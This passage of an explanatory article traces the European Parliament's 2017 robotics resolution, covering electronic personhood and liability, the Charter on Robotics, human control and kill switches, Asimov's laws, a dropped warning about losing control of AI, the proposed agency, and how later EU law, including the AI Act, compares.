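Opening the plenary debate before the vote, Delvaux said that robots are not human beings and that there was no question of treating them as such, according to the European Parliament's record. Therese Comodini Cachia of the EPP told members that the report was prescriptive on only one point, that robots are not human. But Dita Charanzová, a Czech Liberal, called electronic persons "pure science fiction", and Kaja Kallas objected to shifting all the responsibility onto robots or manufacturers.

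After the open letter appeared, Delvaux replied that its signatories had read only part of her report. In *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, Hansens reports that Delvaux said Parliament had asked only for a study of the status and that she preferred the risk management approach. She told Delcker that she had mainly wanted to start a public debate, and that Parliament might eventually decide against the idea.

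Delvaux was right about the adopted text, which treats the status as an option to study. Her preference for risk management is also hard to reconcile with Sharkey's suspicion, because that approach would often make the manufacturer pay. But she had favoured robot personality much more strongly in her own draft, so critics who remembered it had some basis for their criticism.

Parliament wanted to use Article 114 TFEU, which lets the EU harmonise national laws, as the legal basis for the new rules. At the Utrecht seminar, the EU lawyer Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU has the power to grant robots legal personality. He thought a new civil law regime would be difficult to achieve even if Article 114 could be used.

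An earlier case supports his caution. In 2006, the EU's Court of Justice held that the predecessor of Article 114 did not cover the European cooperative society, a new legal form that existed alongside national ones and left national laws unchanged. Creating an electronic person in the same way would probably require Article 352 TFEU, which needs a unanimous vote by the member states. A directive requiring each country to change its own law might avoid the need for unanimity.

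### A robot that cannot pay

If a robot caused €400,000 of harm to a pedestrian but had only €100,000 in its fund, paragraph 59(f) would not settle who owed the other €300,000. Parliament did not say whether the robot would be liable instead of its manufacturer and owner or alongside them.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What the victim receives |
|---|---|---|
| Only the robot is liable | The fund pays €100,000 | €100,000 |
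| The robot and its manufacturer are both liable | The fund pays €100,000 and the manufacturer €300,000 | €400,000, if the manufacturer can pay |
| The robot is not a person, and the manufacturer has €400,000 of insurance | The insurer pays €400,000 | €400,000 |
| Only the robot is liable, and it has €400,000 of insurance | The insurer pays €400,000 | €400,000 |

If only the robot is liable and it has no insurance, the victim loses three quarters of the compensation, because the robot still owes €300,000 but has no money left. Paragraph 52, on full damages for injuries, would protect the size of the claim but would not ensure that the victim could collect it.

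The 2016 draft was clearer on this point than the resolution. Delvaux proposed that the fund limit claims only for damage to property, and expressly exempted other damage. The manufacturer or owner would presumably have owed the pedestrian the remaining €300,000. If the robot had instead done €400,000 of damage to a warehouse, the warehouse's owner would have borne that loss.

Insurance makes the difference in the last two rows, and the victim receives the same amount whether or not the robot is a person. The status does add a defendant, which could help if nobody can identify the owner, or if the manufacturer has gone bankrupt and the robot still has money. But a registered compensation fund could pay such a victim directly. Somebody also has to put in the first €100,000, because the status does not create any money.

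The compensation available also depends on what counts as the robot. Robohub's *Law abiding robots* points out that the software that makes robots autonomous may be in the cloud or in a remote jurisdiction. For example, one program might control 500 delivery robots, with €100,000 set aside for each. A pedestrian injured by one of them could claim from a fund of only €100,000 if each robot is a separate electronic person, but from €50 million if the program is the person. Parliament's definition of a smart robot requires a body, which suggests that the smaller sum would apply.

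### Later verdicts in the EU

On 31 May 2017, the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, rejected any legal status for robots or AI. Its main reason was moral hazard, since liability encourages manufacturers to prevent harm and they would lose that incentive if the robot were liable instead.

In the pedestrian's case, suppose better sensors would cost €150,000 and prevent the accident. A manufacturer that would owe the full €400,000 should buy them. If the most it can lose is the €100,000 in the fund, it saves €50,000 by letting the accident happen. The committee also rejected the comparison with companies because it thought a natural person is always ultimately responsible for a company. That is overstated, since shareholders usually do not have to pay a company's debts, but the point about incentives does not depend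 on that claim.

The Commission did not propose electronic persons in its AI strategy of April 2018. In 2019, its expert group on liability found the status unnecessary, because harm from even fully autonomous technology can generally be traced to risks that existing persons or companies should bear. The group thought an electronic person would need its own assets, which would in effect cap liability. Victims would then seek compensation from the people behind the robot, as creditors sometimes do with the people behind a company.

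Parliament dropped the idea in its liability resolution of October 2020, less than four years after the 2017 resolution. It wrote that AI systems did not need legal personality, since the harm they cause nearly always results from somebody building, deploying or interfering with them. The recitals to its draft regulation stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. On the same day, in a separate resolution on intellectual property, Parliament opposed legal personality for AI because of its effect on the incentives of human creators.

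### Courts and legislators since then

Courts have rarely had to decide whether AI can be liable, but a small Canadian case came close. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told him. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called the argument remarkable, rejected it and ordered the airline to pay. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant had warned about much the same kind of defence, though the airline tried it without any law on electronic persons to rely on.

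The UK Supreme Court held in 2023 that an AI system cannot be named as the inventor in a patent application, and a US federal appeals court held in 2025 that a copyrighted work must have a human author. Both courts were interpreting particular statutes, so the rulings offer little guidance on whether a legislature should make AI liable for damage.

AI agents that trade and sign up for services on their own have since revived interest in the idea. In July 2025, the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, published a discussion paper that raised legal personality for some AI systems as a radical option for addressing gaps in liability, but did not recommend it.

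Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and colleagues were more favourable in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that society can separate, and suggest giving an AI agent only those that solve a practical problem, for instance so that there is somebody to penalise when the agent breaks a contract. Their proposal is fairly close to paragraph 59(f) as adopted. An agent whose owner can pay does not need the status, so the argument is most persuasive for an agent that has money but no identifiable owner, a case that Parliament did not discuss in 2017.

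In August 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, warned that systems which merely seem conscious would lead people to demand rights and even citizenship for AI, and he urged companies not to build them. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said governments would have to decide whether to recognise AIs as legal persons. He pointed out that humans make a company's decisions, whereas an AI could run a business by itself. Nevejans had made the same distinction in 2016 to argue that the comparison with companies fails.

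Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and the natural environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient and preventing them from marrying or owning property. The EU has no comparable ban, but neither its AI Act nor its 2024 Product Liability Directive makes an AI system a legal person. Both place duties on people and companies.

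## The engineers' code, Asimov's laws, long-term risk and the proposed agency

Liability rules decide who pays after a robot hurts somebody. In its 2017 resolution, the European Parliament also wanted to prevent such accidents through ethical rules for engineers, human control over machines and possibly a new European agency.

### The Charter on Robotics

The European Parliament put most of its ethical rules into the Charter on Robotics, and wanted the Commission to take the Charter's principles into account when proposing laws on robots. The Charter has four parts:

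- a voluntary code of conduct for robotics engineers
- a code for research ethics committees, the panels that review research involving human participants
- a "licence" for designers, with 13 instructions
- a "licence" for users, with eight

The Charter's licences for designers and users are mainly lists of duties. The word "licence" is misleading, because nobody would issue or revoke them and a designer would not need one to build a robot. Designers should protect privacy and keep robots predictable, for example, and users may not turn a robot into a weapon. Users are also entitled to use a robot without fear of harm and to expect it to do its job, but Parliament did not say who would be responsible for meeting either entitlement.

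In her 2016 study for JURI, Nevejans compared the users' licence to a software licence, which binds people only if they agree to it in a contract. She thought the designers' licence was weaker still, with only moral force unless a designer accepted it in a contract with a customer. The usual penalty for breaking a voluntary code is exclusion from the group that adopted it. Even so, she thought Europe should at least develop a charter while it had no binding text on robot ethics.

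The engineers' code is voluntary, but it might have more effect through research funding. Parliament wanted public and private funders to request a risk assessment with every application for robotics research. If a funder made the assessment a condition of its grants, every applicant would have to provide one.

The code's main principles are beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no harm), autonomy and justice. These are the standard principles of medical ethics, and parts of the code are easier to apply in a hospital than on a street. Under the code, engineers should obtain people's informed consent before any interaction between human and machine. A patient can consent before a robot helps to operate on her, but engineers cannot get consent from everyone a delivery robot passes on the pavement.

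One demanding safeguard in the designers' licence is that a designer should obtain a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee before testing a robot in a real environment. The committee would have to be independent of the research and include both specialists and lay members. It could withdraw its approval if a study became unethical. Universities often have such committees, but a start-up with ten prototypes probably does not, so if the rule were binding, somebody would have to provide one.

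Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the University of Oxford, reviewed the 2016 draft in a July 2016 comment for the Oxford Martin School, which Robohub also carried. He found that the codes and licences mixed "mom-and-apple pie phrases" about dignity and justice with real ethical principles and concrete ideas, but had little overall theory. EU law now contains something similar to several of the concrete ideas.

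### What the foresight study contributed

The Scientific Foresight Unit, which helped draw up the Charter, also managed the 2016 study of cyber-physical systems for Parliament's Science and Technology Options Assessment panel (STOA). JURI had requested the study to inform Delvaux's working group.

*How will robots change our lives?* (van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos, 2016) describes how researchers looked ahead to 2050 in three phases. They first surveyed technical trends in areas such as health care, farming and transport. Technical experts and social scientists then considered the possible effects, which led to a set of scenarios. Finally, the researchers worked backwards from these scenarios to identify current laws that might need changing. They considered, for example, who would be responsible if a self-driving car had an accident while taking an unaccompanied child to school. A European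 Parliament policy briefing then set out the conclusions for seven policy areas, along with the committees concerned.

It is hard to tell how much the study shaped the Charter. Delvaux's draft of 31 May 2016 already contained the Charter in nearly its final form, and van Woensel and colleagues presented the study a month later as a tool for committees preparing their opinions on that draft. The study's influence on the vocabulary is easier to see. The draft called only for a definition of smart robots, but the adopted text also calls for a definition of cyber-physical systems. Ádám Kósa, a Hungarian member, had proposed a recital defining these systems in almost the same words as the study. His proposal is among the first 132 committee amendments, published in the European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016).

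### Human control "at all times"

In paragraph 3, Parliament considered it essential to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times". Delvaux's draft contained no such demand. In opinions attached to the committee report, the employment committee had asked for design processes that ensure human control, and the civil liberties committee had asked that robots obey people and never harm them.

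Parliament did not define control, and paragraph 3's demand for it is hard to reconcile with Parliament's definition of autonomy as the absence of external control. If control meant directing every decision, the paragraph would rule out autonomous robots, which Parliament clearly did not intend. The paragraph makes more sense as a demand that somebody can always step in, and the Charter includes some ways to do so.

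Under the engineers' code, a robot should have a model of which actions it can reverse and how, so that a user can undo a mistake. For example, a warehouse robot could take down a box it had put on the wrong shelf. Some events can't be undone, such as a delivery robot's collision, but the model could still help with irreversible actions, because a robot that recognises them could slow down or ask a human first.

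Designers should also include "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", as long as these are consistent with reasonable design objectives. The qualification is sensible because cutting the power, which makes a lawnmower safe, may cause an accident if the machine is a self-driving car on a motorway.

Parliament wanted designers to make a robot's decisions traceable so that people could work out what it did. In paragraph 12, it said advanced robots should have a "black box" that records every transaction, including the logic behind the machine's decisions. In the annex, it called for accident investigators to have access to source code and input data. This access could have helped victims prove a defect.

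Parliament went too far, however, in requiring that it must "always be possible" to reduce an AI system's computations to a form humans can understand. A black box can record what a robot's cameras saw and that the robot then turned left, but this record may not be enough to explain the turn if the decision came from a neural network with millions of numerical settings. Sandberg had warned that designing robots so people can verify their behaviour means giving up some methods, including deep neural networks. He also doubted that people could follow a robot's full reasoning, since they get confused by logic trees only three or four layers deep. On a literal reading, paragraph 12 would exclude much of the AI in today's most capable robots.

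The designers' licence also requires robots to be identifiable as robots when they interact with people. This fits Parliament's concern in paragraph 3 that children, elderly people and people with disabilities might become emotionally attached to machines. Nevejans feared that robots that simulate emotions could make people forget that a machine cannot feel. She cited concerns that soldiers might risk their lives for a robot they had grown fond of. But a label would not help such soldiers, because they already know the robot is a machine.

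### Asimov's laws

The most unusual passage in the resolution concerns the laws of robotics that Isaac Asimov, an American science fiction writer, introduced in a 1942 short story:

1. A robot must not injure a human, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. It must obey human orders, unless this would break the first law.
3. It must protect itself, unless this would break either of the other laws.

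Asimov later added a "zeroth" law, which takes priority over the others and forbids a robot to harm humanity or let it come to harm.

In recital T, Parliament applied Asimov's laws to the people who design, make and operate robots, because nobody can turn the laws into "machine code". A manufacturer would therefore have to build robots that do not hurt people, that follow instructions and that avoid damaging themselves.

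The European Parliament's 2016 draft treated Asimov's laws as directed at the designers, producers and operators of robots "until such time, if ever, that robots become or are made self-aware". Delvaux seemed to imply that self-aware robots might one day have to obey the laws themselves.

Nevejans objected that Asimov's laws are a literary device. Asimov made them vague on purpose to produce better plots, so they could not serve as legal principles even if somebody managed to program them. He also wrote them for robots, and she thought that applying them to humans misinterpreted them. She was more alarmed by the calm reference to robots' self-awareness, and wanted strict regulation of any research that might make robots conscious.

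Sandberg called the mention of Asimov and self-aware robots a "rhetorical blunder" that invited strange news stories. He agreed with Delvaux that responsibility currently lies with humans and that nobody can program the laws as Asimov wrote them. But he thought she had overlooked that engineers can build parts of our moral and legal codes into software.

JURI removed the reference to self-awareness, as Therese Comodini Cachia and Michał Boni had proposed. They had also wanted Asimov's laws to govern how robots are given autonomy and the ability to learn. The final recital mentions such robots but still directs the laws at people. Eleftherios Synadinos, a Greek member, had wanted to delete the whole recital.

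Recital T has no legal effect. The resolution is not binding, and even in binding EU laws, recitals only help courts to interpret the articles. None of the resolution's numbered paragraphs mentions Asimov, so the recital has nothing to help interpret. His first law would also make a poor legal rule because it has no exceptions. Applied literally, it would forbid manufacturers to sell any car that might injure someone.

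The recital's technical claim is also dated. In January 2024, Google DeepMind described AutoRT, a system in which a language model chooses tasks for robots under a "Robot Constitution" inspired partly by Asimov. The company gave the model these rules in plain English rather than as conventional code, but did not rely on the rules alone for safety. The robots also stopped automatically if the force on their joints became too great, and a human supervisor with an off switch kept them in sight.

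### How the warning about human survival disappeared

In recital I of her draft, Delvaux warned that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". She added that if humanity did not prepare, it might lose control of its creation and its destiny, and might not survive.

Members disagreed about both the date and the danger. Kaja Kallas and two Dutch Liberals, Marietje Schaake and Matthijs van Miltenburg, proposed deleting the recital and gave no reason in their amendment. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, wanted to keep the date but remove the danger. Delvaux proposed the opposite in her own amendment:

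| Version | When AI might surpass humans | Threat to human control and survival |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 draft, recital I | Within a few decades | Included |
| Amendment 60 (Kallas, Schaake and van Miltenburg) | Deleted | Deleted |
| Amendment 61 (Voss) | Within a few decades | Deleted |
| Amendment 64 (Delvaux) | In the long term | Included |
| Adopted resolution, recital P | In the long term | Absent |

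The adopted wording therefore combines Delvaux's date with Voss's cut. Parliament acknowledged that AI "could surpass human intellectual capacity" but no longer explained why this might matter. JURI also removed the draft's optimistic prediction of "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term, a cut Delvaux herself had proposed. Kallas and her colleagues had tried to delete the opening recital about Frankenstein's monster, but it remained.

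Nevejans had supported the warning. She pointed out that Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk had recently spoken about the dangers of AI, and thought their warnings gave people some reason to be afraid. She suggested identifying and regulating the kinds of research that could endanger humanity, such as research on self-replicating robots.

In paragraph 7, Parliament asked for research into the "possible long-term risks and opportunities" of robotics and AI, and for a public dialogue about them. This went further than the draft, which asked for research with short-term checks on its results. But without the passage on human control, researchers would have to guess which long-term risks Parliament meant.

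JURI also removed the draft's request that the Commission update the law once robots became more autonomous than anyone could reasonably predict in 2016, though this cut attracted less notice. The adopted resolution omits the request but keeps the planning horizon of 10 to 15 years.

### The proposed agency

Parliament had in mind a much more modest agency than Nevejans, who thought that a European agency could regulate dangerous research. Parliament's agency would provide technical, ethical and regulatory expertise to EU and national public authorities. It would also monitor the use of robots across sectors, identify good practice, recommend regulation and examine consumer protection problems. Parliament wanted its staff to include regulators and outside experts in technology and ethics. The agency might also have run the register of robots, but Parliament did not suggest giving it power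 to inspect robots, ban them or fine their manufacturers.

Delvaux's draft had called for the creation of an agency. In paragraph 16, Parliament asked the Commission only to "consider the designation" of one, which leaves room for giving the job to an existing body. Delvaux also wanted the agency to have a proper budget, but her draft stated that the proposal would have no financial implications. Parliament corrected this inconsistency in paragraph 67, acknowledging that a new agency would cost money.

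The best argument for an agency is that similar software can be used in cars, hospitals and warehouses, where different authorities may each see only part of a problem. But the EU already had specialist bodies for some kinds of robots, such as its aviation safety agency for drones, so a general robotics agency would have needed a clear division of work with them.

### Later guidelines and the AI Act

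In April 2019, a group of experts appointed by the Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. These are voluntary, like the engineers' code, but apply to AI in general, not just robots. They set out seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency and accountability. The experts thought people should be able to demand a suitable explanation when an AI system significantly affects their lives, a position close to paragraph 12 of the resolution. Unlike Parliament, they accepted that an explanation is not always possible, and suggested other safeguards, such as audits, when it isn't.

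The AI Act of 2024 turned some similar ideas into binding law:

| Idea in the 2017 resolution | Nearest rule in the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Black box and traceable decisions | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically (Article 12) | Does not yet apply to AI in machinery |
| Human control, kill switches and reversibility | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems, override or reverse their output and stop them safely (Article 14) | Does not yet apply to AI in machinery |
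| Robots identifiable as robots | Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious (Article 50) | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Research on long-term risks | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk (Article 55) | Applies since 2 August 2025 |

For high-risk systems, the original Act set dates of 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. A manufacturer of delivery robots therefore does not have to comply with Articles 12 and 14 in December 2026 under either timetable. A provider of hiring software does, unless the dates are postponed.

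Article 55 of the AI Act is the closest EU law comes to the warning in Delvaux's draft. It covers the most capable general-purpose models, and the Act presumes that this group includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must test these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In the recitals, the legislators mention problems of human control and models that copy themselves, which recalls Nevejans's concern about self-replicating robots. Unlike Parliament in 2017, they gave companies specific duties to deal with such risks.

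The Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, partly to supervise general-purpose AI models. A panel of independent scientists advises it, much as outside experts would have worked for the agency Parliament proposed. But the AI Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency, and it focuses more on AI models than on robots. It also has stronger powers, since it can demand information from companies and evaluate their models. The Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since August 2026.

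These similarities do not prove that the 2017 resolution shaped the AI Act. The Act's recitals refer to the 2019 guidelines and to ethical principles that Parliament requested in a separate resolution of October 2020. That resolution lists the 2017 one among its references, so the documented connection is indirect. Logging and off switches were also ordinary safety engineering long before 2017, as in aircraft flight recorders and emergency stops on factory machines, so legislators could easily have arrived at similar rules without the Charter.
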